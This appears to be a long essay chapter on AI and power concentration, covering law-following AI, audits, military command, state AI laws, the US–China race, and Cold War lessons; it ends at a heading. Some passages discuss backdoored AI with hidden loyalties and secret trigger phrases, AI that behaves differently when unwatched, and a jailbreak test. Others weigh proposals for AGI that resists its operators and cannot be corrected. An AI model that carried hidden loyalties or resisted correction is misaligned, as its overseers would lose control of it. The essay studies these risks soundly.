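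Existing laws may also be poorly suited to AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale. A police officer may read a stranger's public posts, for example, but an AI system could read everyone's and compile a file on each critic of the government. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for an AI. If a tax agency's AI audited the president's opponents more often than other people, there might be no record of a decision to do so.

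A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliamentary approval. After that, an AI that followed every new law would have helped him. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI to prioritize core constitutional and criminal law, which is usually harder to change.

Even a perfect law-following AI would replace only part of the check that human officials provide. It would refuse to shoot a president's rivals, but it would promptly carry out a legal order that human officials might delay, leak or argue about. It is still the closest substitute anyone has proposed for a soldier's refusal to obey an illegal order. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cautiously calls the technology "plausibly desirable".

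### Audits, whistleblowers and shared command

Building an AI to follow the law is no use if someone has secretly made it loyal to someone else. To look for hidden loyalties, an auditor would need to see how the developer trained the system as well as test how it behaves, because tests alone could miss a loyalty that shows only in rare situations. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an AI behaves the same when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase makes it stop following the law. Auditors will probably use AI in their work, and it would be risky to use AI from the company they are auditing.

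Hadshar supports these audits but thinks they address only part of the problem and could backfire by helping one power-seeker against another. For instance, an audit might assure a president that a company's staff had not tampered with its AI. The president could then safely order a version loyal only to the president.

People inside the company may know things that an audit misses. A researcher who saw a colleague tampering with a model could warn the authorities, provided the law protected whistleblowers from being fired or sued. This safeguard is cheap and needs no new technology. But it depends on people seeing what happens, and AI is already doing a growing share of AI research. A company that needed only a dozen human researchers would have few potential whistleblowers, and its leaders could choose them for their loyalty.

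For military AI, the aim would be to stop any one person from commanding all of it. A country could split its AI forces between separate commands, buy them from different suppliers, and require several officials to approve any use inside its own borders. Requiring drone operators to act together would not be enough to restrain a president. Similarly, two officers have to act together to launch an American nuclear missile from its silo, but the president alone can order the launch. At least one approval would therefore have to come from someone the president could not dismiss.

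Sharing command slows the army down because several people must approve its orders, and an enemy could paralyse it by killing one of them. If the commanders fell out, the army might split, and a coup that would have been quick might become a civil war. Requiring shared approval only for domestic operations would weaken national defence less, although a determined president might call a domestic operation a foreign one.

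Hadshar wants to spread the ability to understand events as well as the ability to command. She would give legislators, judges and investigative journalists AI as good as the executive's. A judge could not review thousands of machine-made decisions a day without such help.

### More developers, or smaller steps

If several companies have equally good AI, none of them has exclusive access. A government can buy from more than one and use one company's system to check another's. But Davidson expects only a few very large projects to survive, because a model trained with far more computing power is so much better that no army would settle for the weaker one. The survivors might also all sell obedient AI to the same president. Competition therefore gives better protection against a coup by a company than against one by a head of state. (Merging the companies into a single national project would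 create the opposite problem, by giving whoever ran it the only strong AI in the country.)

Dickens's more ambitious plan is to give everyone a series of models, each slightly better than the last. It depends on the public's copies of the old model together being able to defeat the developer's copies of the new one. Suppose the public runs 100 million copies of the old model and the developer can run 1 million of the new one. If each new copy is worth 10 old ones in a conflict, the developer has the equivalent of 10 million old copies and loses. If each is worth 200, the developer has the equivalent of 200 million and could win. Each step up in capability would therefore have to be small, and someone would have to measure it before the developer took it.

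The old copies would also have to run on computers that the developer could not switch off, whereas the most capable models now run in large data centres. The copies' owners would have to notice the danger and act together. Dickens thinks the plan is unlikely to work, and that wide access is probably not worth the added danger from both misuse and misaligned AI.

### AI with no master

Friederich draws a more radical conclusion from the danger of obedient AI. AI that does what its operators want will sooner or later have bad operators, Friederich argues, so liberal democracies should aim for AGI that isn't built to obey any operator. It would respect human rights and support people's welfare, but would resist anyone who tried to take control of it. Friederich compares it to a constitutional court, and to universities, whose norms of scepticism and disinterestedness make them harder for politicians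 to control. The state would not have to own it, just as private companies run the electricity supply in some countries.

To resist a takeover, such an AI would need some goals of its own. Friederich admits that it might also develop preferences that nobody planned, perhaps about whether people should live in big cities, and that people might go along with some of these to keep their relationship with it working. If its preferences conflicted badly with human welfare, the result would be the catastrophic misalignment that most safety researchers are trying to prevent.

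Dickens sees a similar problem with a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy. It would have to refuse any attempt to change that goal, so people could not correct a mistake in its design. One reader suggested building a correctable AI first and having it design the protector. Another replied that the problem would remain, because people would still have to trust the AI that designed the protector.

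Few people in AI safety share Friederich's goal, and for now pursuing it looks unwise. Law-following AI offers some of the same protection against a would-be dictator while leaving people able to correct the AI and change the laws it follows. But if Dickens is right that any small group in control of a superintelligence could ignore the law, that group could also retrain its AI to ignore the law, a possibility that Friederich's proposal at least addresses.

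### What the law required in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Its main duties, as listed in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), are that developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

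The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which is important because plotters might never release their best system. But companies give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of these risks, and California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. State officials might therefore learn of a danger that voters and journalists could not.

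In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel that SB 53 gives employees for reporting concerns. But the law's new protections apply mainly to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovered a hidden loyalty might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation would not deter anyone who expected to take control of the government. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent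 audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws would make a secret plot somewhat harder to hide, but they were written to prevent other disasters. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or very large financial losses from AI that helps people make weapons, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A chief executive who kept full control of a model and used it to take over a government might fall outside this definition.

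None of the three laws requires AI to refuse unlawful orders or requires auditors to look for hidden loyalties, although an Illinois audit might find one. Nor do they require several people to share command of military AI, preserve competition between developers, or require a company to release its current model to the public before it uses a better one. States could add some of these duties for the companies they regulate, but they have no authority over the armed forces. Congress or the Pentagon would have to set the rules on who commands military AI and which orders it must refuse.

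## Should democracies build the strongest AI first?

A democracy's domestic AI safeguards would not bind foreign governments. If the United States required audits of its AI companies and split the command of its military AI, a dictatorship that did neither might build superintelligence first. Some writers conclude that democracies have to stay ahead of dictatorships in AI, and that domestic safeguards will be worth little if democracies fall behind.

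### The case for a lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that democracies should build the strongest AI first. He expects superintelligence to get through decades of military research in a few years, and uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how large an advantage that could give. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, such as guided bombs and tank sights that worked in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31.

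Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Swarms of tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and better sensors might find its submarines. A dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries and use robot police to make revolt at home impossible. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and his argument doesn't depend on American values being right. He trusts democracy because it lets people try things and correct their errors.

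Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Its members would secure their supply of chips, keep chips from their adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

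Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways the AI contest between the United States and China could go. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Beijing puts them to work faster, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from several of the measures it recommends.

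The case for democracies building the strongest AI first combines three claims: that they can get a long lead, that the lead would give them time to make AI safe, and that it would preserve liberal institutions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a country could get two years ahead and waste the time, or use it to make AI safe and still become a dictatorship.

### How far behind is China?

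The best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026, according to estimates that Anthropic calls uncertain. Developers in either country may also hold back their strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than it appears to outsiders.

A longer lead would be worth a great deal. If AI in both countries kept to the pace that METR found, with the length of task it can complete doubling every 3.6 months, the leader's AI could handle tasks longer than its rival's by a factor of

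2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3 with a six-month lead,

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 with a lead of one year, and

2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100 with a lead of two.

The United States would therefore need a far bigger advantage than it now has to match Anthropic's better scenario.

Anthropic thinks chips could give America a lead in AI. It cites a projection that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies partly make up for this by getting round American export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in south-east Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad.

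Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses them of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and suggests that Congress clarify that it is illegal. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that lets Chinese laboratories avoid investing in their own data. But Anthropic also credits those laboratories with world-class talent. A crackdown could widen the gap considerably if distillation explains most of their success, but may do little if their researchers' skill matters more.

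Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes Anthropic's reasoning in the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that export controls could push China to build its own advanced chip industry and encourage manufacturers to arrange their supply chains to avoid future controls. These effects come late, so they matter more if AI takes a long time to change the balance of power, as Ding expects. He compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would put AI to use more quickly, since its businesses have adopted cloud computing at only half the American rate. Ding also cites researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American AI developers too.

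Ding also jokes that AGI is always two years away. The joke is less convincing than it was in May, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. His point about slow adoption is still persuasive, since an army with a brilliant drone design still has to build the drones and teach its officers to use them. AI might speed up that work too, but nobody knows by how much.

Others doubt that the United States could keep a long lead even if it gained one. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute describes China as an aggressive "fast follower" whose models tend to trail by only months and cost far less. He notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could build power stations faster and steal the rest of what it needed, because American laboratories were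 easy to infiltrate. Politics could shorten the lead too. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have been more accurate than those about political coalitions, and that Washington has loosened export controls although he expected it to tighten security.

So a lead of several months exists, and tighter controls would probably lengthen it. A two-year lead looks like the optimistic end of what policy could achieve.

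### Would the leader use the time?

Safety work might require a country to pause AI development just when rivals could catch up. Aschenbrenner imagines stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving itself, to make sure that people can still control it. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would also make companies rush their tests and governments reluctant to regulate.

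It also argues that Chinese companies take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

An American lead over China would not give any single American company time to stop. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are a few weeks apart, a company that paused for six months would fall behind the other two, no matter how far behind Chinese companies were. The companies could use the lead to pause only if they stopped together or the government made them stop. Amodei has since called for laws that would slow them all.

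Measures that lengthen a lead may also make it harder to agree on safety. Anthropic expects China to cooperate more readily when the United States is well ahead. Ding expects chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if inspectors come to rely on monitoring devices built into chips, because China would have fewer American chips to monitor. He is also not convinced that a large lead is safer. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which, if each team knows only its own progress, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at higher ones.

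Two essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether reaching AGI sooner would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the years before AGI are dangerous because countries can't tell how close their rivals are and may misjudge them, so getting there sooner could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage expects a rush to encourage cutting corners, which would lead to accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument is strongest if everyone can see when AGI arrives. If AI companies keep their best systems private, countries could still be guessing about their rivals long afterwards.

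### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. It concludes from these assumptions that a race would be disastrous for whoever enters it.

If China saw the United States about to build a system that could disable China's nuclear weapons, it might attack data centres and chip factories while it still could, perhaps by hacking or with conventional missiles, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, each with a problem. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but satellites can detect data centres, and the Manhattan Project leaked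 to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Chinese spying would erase the American lead if it succeeded and give China more reason to attack if it failed.

Even if the United States gets through that stage, it would gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, because other countries could catch up after a gradual improvement. People are also most likely to lose control of AI when it improves suddenly, since methods that worked on one system may fail on a vastly more capable one. The more capable system would be able to defeat any army, including the American one.

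If the AI stays under human control, the people who run the project have the same advantage over Congress that the country has over China. Dickens makes this argument too, and Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes the problem worse by forcing the project to work fast and in secret. Designing an AI that answers to democratic institutions would take time and public debate.

One reply is that this argument doesn't apply to a country that only wants to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" for a similar reason, since it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. But its paper also describes a "country of geniuses in a data center" and an overwhelming American advantage that deters aggression. Chinese generals could reasonably see that as the race to superintelligence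 Katzke and Futerman describe. A smaller lead would frighten them less, but democracies would also need it less urgently.

Aschenbrenner agrees that the temptation to strike first would be tremendous. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. This deal has the problem that Acemoglu and Robinson identified in promises from the rich to the poor. Once the United States had its decisive advantage, nothing would force it to keep its word, and China would know that when deciding whether to accept. The offer would also come just when an attack was most tempting.

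### Can rivals agree to hold back?

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why even a careful government might race. Suppose American leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, and they consider that outcome just as bad. They will therefore build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would change their minds.

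Aschenbrenner thinks no such agreement would last, because if a lead of a few months could be decisive, either side could win by starting a secret crash programme. He argues that arms control is more stable when both sides keep thousands of weapons, because secretly building a few more gains little.

Katzke and Futerman reply that neither side would want to cheat. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that China holds back. For the United States, holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth

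2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. The United States would hardly need to trust China at all.

This result depends heavily on the payoffs. Permanent domination by a rival ought to be much worse than 0 for a government that cares above all about survival. If it is −50, holding back is worth

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50,

and the United States needs to be about 86% sure of China. (If a race between the two is itself worth −25 instead of 1, because either might lose it, the figure falls to about 76%.) And if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, because leaders believed they could control superintelligence and use it well, racing would pay whatever China did. That is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players both end up worse off. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore mostly about how good it would be to win. A model by RAND,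 an American research institute, makes the choice depend on how leaders perceive the benefits of moving first and the risks, so a government that had never heard a convincing warning might race when a better-informed one would not.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting cheating because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The second expectation looks weaker than it did in 2024. Companies now use commercial AI to do AI research, so the same chips could serve customers and improve the next model on the same day. Inspectors would have to know what the computers were being used for, as well as where they were.

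Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the "AI 2027" scenario, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to address both cheating and secrecy. The deal, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would ban rapid self-improvement and delay superintelligence until around 2040. Data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their methods, while those serving customers would stay private. If the deal broke down, each country could use a kill switch to destroy computing power that the other had added since signing it, so a country that cheated would gain much less from a head start. Both countries would also need to trust the switches, since a false alarm could destroy a large part of both economies.

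Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejects the race altogether. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that Amodei's coalition strategy is against American interests because machines would be the only winners. He is right if nobody can control superintelligence, but that is much less clear otherwise.

### What would bind the winner?

A democratic lead in AI might not make liberal institutions safer, even without a war or a loss of control. Drexel points out that technology doesn't automatically carry its inventors' values. American engineers built the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. Chinese rules already require AI to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel complains that the United States has no comparable idea of what democratic AI should do, and fears that cheap Chinese systems will spread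 more widely than slightly better American ones.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the winner has a much larger lead. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the entire economy, build an army of machines, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival AI. The board could choose to hand power back, but until it did, it would be governing the world without a mandate.

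Forethought calls this scenario speculative, since it requires an intelligence explosion that is fast and long, and that one project can carry out without much outside help. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. No higher authority could do the same to a government, though other countries might threaten war or cut off its chipmaking supplies.

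To make any world government that emerged less dangerous, the note favours a project run by several democracies, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. That precaution seems reasonable, given that a recent Council on Foreign Relations volume counts the United States among democracies that are "stumbling and backsliding". The agreement would be temporary, with a set date for renegotiation, like the one once made by the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat.

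Votes in such a project would be hard to allocate fairly. With one vote per country, each person in about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times the power of an American. If each person had a vote instead, a country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought suggests fixed voting weights but admits they could become very unfair as populations changed.

Most of humanity would have no vote. Forethought gives several reasons for leaving out non-democracies, including a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone adds only about one more. This way of counting makes exclusion seem like a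 small loss, because it treats cutting an electorate from 8 billion people to 800 million as no worse than cutting it from ten people to one.

Member governments would need a way to enforce these rules, because a board that could disarm every army could also ignore the date its mandate expired. To stop it, they would need some physical control over the project, such as data centres on their own territory that they could shut down, and they would have to keep that control as the AI improved. They could also agree to build AI that refuses to help any member dominate the rest, though this raises the same problems as AI that refuses a president's illegal orders. Governments should insist on any such safeguards before the project succeeds.

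### If trade no longer binds countries

Most countries will not build the most advanced AI. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), an essay that describes itself as fairly speculative, extends the argument about workers to countries. Trading partners follow common rules partly because they gain from each other's goods. The essay contrasts maritime powers, which depend on trade and so have a reason to protect shipping and keep agreements, with continental powers, which rely on their own territory and resources. AGI could make one country so productive that it no longer needed the others, and that country might then stop supporting rules that limit how it treats them.

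Suppose an American company buys a machine part from Germany for $80 because it would cost $100 to make at home. A German embargo would cost the company $20 a part. If robots bring the American cost down to $81, the embargo would cost only $1 a part, and if they bring it down to $50, the company will already have stopped buying from Germany. Germany might still sell America something else, because even a very productive country has limited land, energy and machines, but its threats to cut off trade would be less effective.

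This could take a long time. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* notes that no country can make every essential product, and that none could produce advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. *AI Meets Trade* estimates that ordinary AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per head in large and rich economies over the next decade, and that countries slow to adopt it can still gain from cheaper imports. Those countries would be richer but, like a citizen living on a dividend, would have nothing to withhold as a result.

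Foreigners are also in a weaker position than American workers. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* observes that Americans who lose their jobs still have political power, and that their government could tax or expropriate the leading AI labs. People in Portugal or Kenya have no vote in that decision.

### What can middle powers do?

Chips are middle powers' strongest source of leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. In a plan published by Forethought, Davidson proposes that middle powers use such assets to demand the same access to American AI that American companies and the American military get. He argues that they should also host data centres and invest in AI companies, so that cutting off their access would be expensive.

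If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to supply China instead. Davidson sees no other way to make the demand credible. But carrying out the threat would give the most advanced chips to the dictatorship that Amodei's coalition is meant to contain. The threat is therefore most believable from a government that fears American domination nearly as much as Chinese domination. Davidson suggests kill switches here too, so that allies could destroy American data centres if the United States broke its word after building superintelligence.

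As a second line of defence, the superintelligence itself would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks the United States might accept this, since it could still get as rich as it liked. But the refusal would protect other countries only if Americans couldn't remove it by retraining the AI, so they would have to permanently give up the power to change it, which Davidson admits is extreme. More modest demands could start now, such as publishing the rules that the US government's AI follows and making military AI obey international law.

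Others want middle powers to depend less on American AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that countries without their own leading models will by default bear all the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. He thinks they should build some together. Davidson thinks catching up with the United States is too hard to be worth trying. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends an intermediate option, in which the governments of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would commit to buying from one another's companies, giving those companies enough customers to grow.

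A country that relies on an ally for AI can at least get the terms in writing. Chatham House calls aligning with one superpower a bet that it will stay willing and able to provide access. It advises governments to get treaty guarantees and keep enough experts of their own to switch suppliers. The Trump administration's "Pax Silica", a coalition for AI supply chains, gives members a chance to ask for such terms. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle and great powers will grow, but that the great powers will still need resources and partners abroad.

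The European Union could also set technical standards and pay for public goods that neither superpower provides. It would preserve some working democracies if American democracy failed, and Davidson thinks many middle-power democracies look sturdier than America's. He accepts that more strong powers could also mean more wars, more reckless competition and less control over biological weapons. He expects middle powers to get better terms the earlier they ask, whatever they choose, because the United States would need them less with each year of faster American growth.

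## What does the Cold War teach?

Many writers on AI compare the contest between the United States and China to the Cold War. The Cold War lasted more than forty years, each side could have destroyed the other, and the liberal democracies outlived their opponent. People have drawn four lessons for AI from it: a free country can outlast a dictatorship by staying healthy at home, rivalry pushes governments to treat people better, deterrence keeps the peace, and enemies can agree to limit their weapons. All four are partly true, but much of that truth depended on governments needing people or on missiles being easy to count.

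### Kennan's bet on patience

In February 1946 George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, sent Washington *The Long Telegram*, about Soviet policy. He wrote that Soviet leaders ignored reasoned argument but retreated when they met force, and that communism spread in societies that already had serious problems. He therefore saw a government's success in solving its own country's problems as a victory over Moscow. He ended by warning that the greatest danger was for Americans "to become like those with whom we are coping".

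The following year Kennan (1947) turned this into a strategy he called containment, in a magazine article signed "X". The United States would resist Soviet expansion firmly and for a long time, avoid threats and bluster, and always leave Soviet leaders a way to back down without humiliation. Kennan considered what ten or fifteen years of this would do to the Soviet Union, and expected the strain to end in either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power.

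His reasons were mostly about people. Forced labour and war had exhausted the population, and he thought even the cruellest dictatorship could drive people only so far. Factories had grown while roads, housing and farming lagged far behind. The only transfer of supreme power by then, from Lenin to Stalin, had taken 12 years to settle, and millions of people had died in the process. The Communist Party tolerated no independent organisation, so if it split, the country might turn overnight from one of the strongest in the world into one of the weakest.

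The Soviet Union did break up suddenly, after its leaders fell out over Gorbachev's reforms. But this happened 44 years after Kennan's article, and Stalin's death in 1953 had not shaken the state much. China's Communist Party is still in power. It is hard to say how much Kennan's version of containment contributed to the Soviet collapse, since the United States soon adopted a different one. By 1950 a secret policy paper, NSC 68, had made containment largely military, which Kennan regretted for the rest of his life, according to Milestone Documents' *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*. His advice to look after America's own health was vague. Dean Acheson, a senior official who read Kennan's telegram when it arrived, later criticised its recommendations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

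AI could remove most of Kennan's reasons for patience. Machines don't get tired or lose faith in the party, and a succession struggle is less dangerous to a regime if its army is software that obeys whoever controls access to it. A democracy that waited for an automated dictatorship to decay might wait forever. It also might not have time to wait if a lead of a year or two decides the contest, as Aschenbrenner expects.

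In *Containment for AI*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2024) uses Kennan's word for a plan in which every country contains the technology itself, through treaties, licences, technical safety work and companies that hire their own critics. He says this is not containment in the geopolitical sense, and that he shares only Kennan's breadth of approach. But his plan lacks what made Kennan's promising, which was the expectation that the rival would weaken over time. Suleyman expects AI to become cheaper and spread everywhere, much as Europe went from one printing press to about 1,000 in fifty years, so on his own account it will get harder to contain.

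### Did fear of communism make governments kinder?

Norwegian workers failed to get a law on the eight-hour day in 1909 and 1915, but got one in 1919. In between, the Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia, and radicals had won control of Norway's Labour Party and taken it into the Comintern, Moscow's international organisation of revolutionary parties.

Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue in *Reforming to Survive* that fear of revolution was decisive in bringing about reform. In archives, they found that many Norwegian politicians, employers, police and army officers sincerely expected an uprising. One leading Conservative described the choice as "electoral reform or revolution and civil war". Norway had stayed neutral in the First World War, so a debt to returning soldiers cannot explain the reforms.

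*Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, by Rasmussen and Knutsen, compares countries using invitations to the founding of the Comintern. In January 1919, Trotsky invited only the truly radical foreign workers' groups, so the invitations show roughly which governments had most to fear from revolution. The paper reports that countries with invited groups cut working hours by more in the years that followed, even after allowing for economic growth, experience of war and the strength of social democrats. But the invitations were not random, and may partly reflect differences between labour movements that these controls miss.

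Once the fear had passed, Norwegian reforms already in force by 1923–24 survived, but politicians dropped the ones they had only promised. The countries that had faced the greater threat in 1919 still had shorter working hours at the end of the Cold War. Rasmussen and Knutsen attribute this partly to the communist parties founded in those years, which sustained some of the threat.

Evidence from the Cold War itself is weaker. Social spending in 18 rich countries rose from 10.6% of GDP in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the West owed its welfare states to fear of communism. *Guns and Butter* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2011) tested this idea on 16 western European and five communist countries between 1961 and 1989, by checking whether spending in one bloc rose after spending in the other did. It did, but mainly in the 1970s, and there was no sign of a welfare race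 in the 1960s. For the western countries alone, the effect was strong in the 1970s but unclear over the whole period.

Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the blocs competed mostly in weapons during the 1960s and turned to competing in welfare when relations improved. If so, rivalry helped ordinary people most when the military threat was less intense, so a race to build military AI may help them less.

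Sant'Anna and Weller (2019), in *The Threat of Communism during Cold War*, looked at inequality instead. They listed 41 events, such as revolutions and Soviet invasions, gave more weight to nearby ones, and compared them with the share of income going to the richest 1% in 17 rich countries. They left out the United States because its own actions influenced many of the events. The top share fell after communist events nearby, but the effects were small. For example, the 1953 crackdown in East Berlin was associated with a fall of 0.08 percentage points in France and 0.19 in Denmark, when the average share was about 8%. It's also odd to count a crackdown as a sign that communism was spreading, since it may have put western workers off communism.

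Sant'Anna and Weller found stronger effects where unions were strong. That fits the idea that a foreign threat helps people who already have leverage at home.

The Cold War could also weaken that leverage. Jacobin's *The Cold War Made It Harder for the Left to Win* (2022) argues that the Cold War obstructed social democratic reform. Sant'Anna and Weller cite historical work finding that anti-communist laws made American unions more docile. Inequality has risen in rich countries since the 1980s, as the fear theory would predict after communism declined, but Social Europe's *Did Socialism Keep Capitalism Equal* lists the end of communism as only one of five possible causes.

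### Civil rights and foreign opinion

Rivalry also helped people by making American officials worry about how their country looked to Africans and Asians, whose support both superpowers wanted. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, arguing in its brief that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills", as quoted in Inkstick's *Foreign Policy Lessons from Brown v. Board of Education*.

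The legal historian Mary Dudziak argued in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, and later in the book *Cold War Civil Rights*, that such worries helped bring about reform. The brief led her to newly declassified State Department files, which Emory Law describes as a gold mine of detail on how discrimination was damaging foreign relations. The files are good evidence of the government's motives, but weaker evidence of the judges' motives. Dudziak found no direct evidence that the judges discussed foreign relations when deciding the case, according to SuperSummary's *Cold War Civil Rights*, though several had travelled abroad and heard the criticism.

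Reforms made for the sake of appearances may also change little in practice. The State Department publicised the 1954 ruling abroad at once, but ten years later only about 1% of black children in the South went to school with white children. It took a mass movement at home to change that. Meanwhile, segregationists exploited the Cold War by accusing civil rights activists of being communists.

### Would rivalry still help people who aren't needed?

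Fear of revolution works only if a revolution might succeed. Suppose that a revolution would cost a country's elite 100, and that a reform costing them 5 would cut the chance of one from 10% to 2%. (These numbers are invented.) The reform saves them

(0.10 − 0.02) × 100 = 8,

so they accept it. If AI surveillance and robot police have already cut the chance to 1%, the reform can save them at most 1, and they refuse.

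Communist governments also expanded welfare because they were short of workers. Before East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, about 3.6 million people had left for the West, many of them young and skilled. Better benefits were one way to persuade others to stay. A government that had machines to do the work could let people leave, and might even save money by doing so.

Competition for a good reputation could last longer. If China paid every citizen a generous income from AI, American voters would ask for the same, and their politicians would have to respond as long as elections still worked. Governments would also care about foreign opinion while they needed allies, bases or chip factories abroad. But a country that could do without allies could ignore its foreign critics, which neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could do during the Cold War.

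The Norwegian case is another reason to act early, because employers and governments may drop their promises once they no longer depend on people. Even after a reform is enacted, people would need to defend it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

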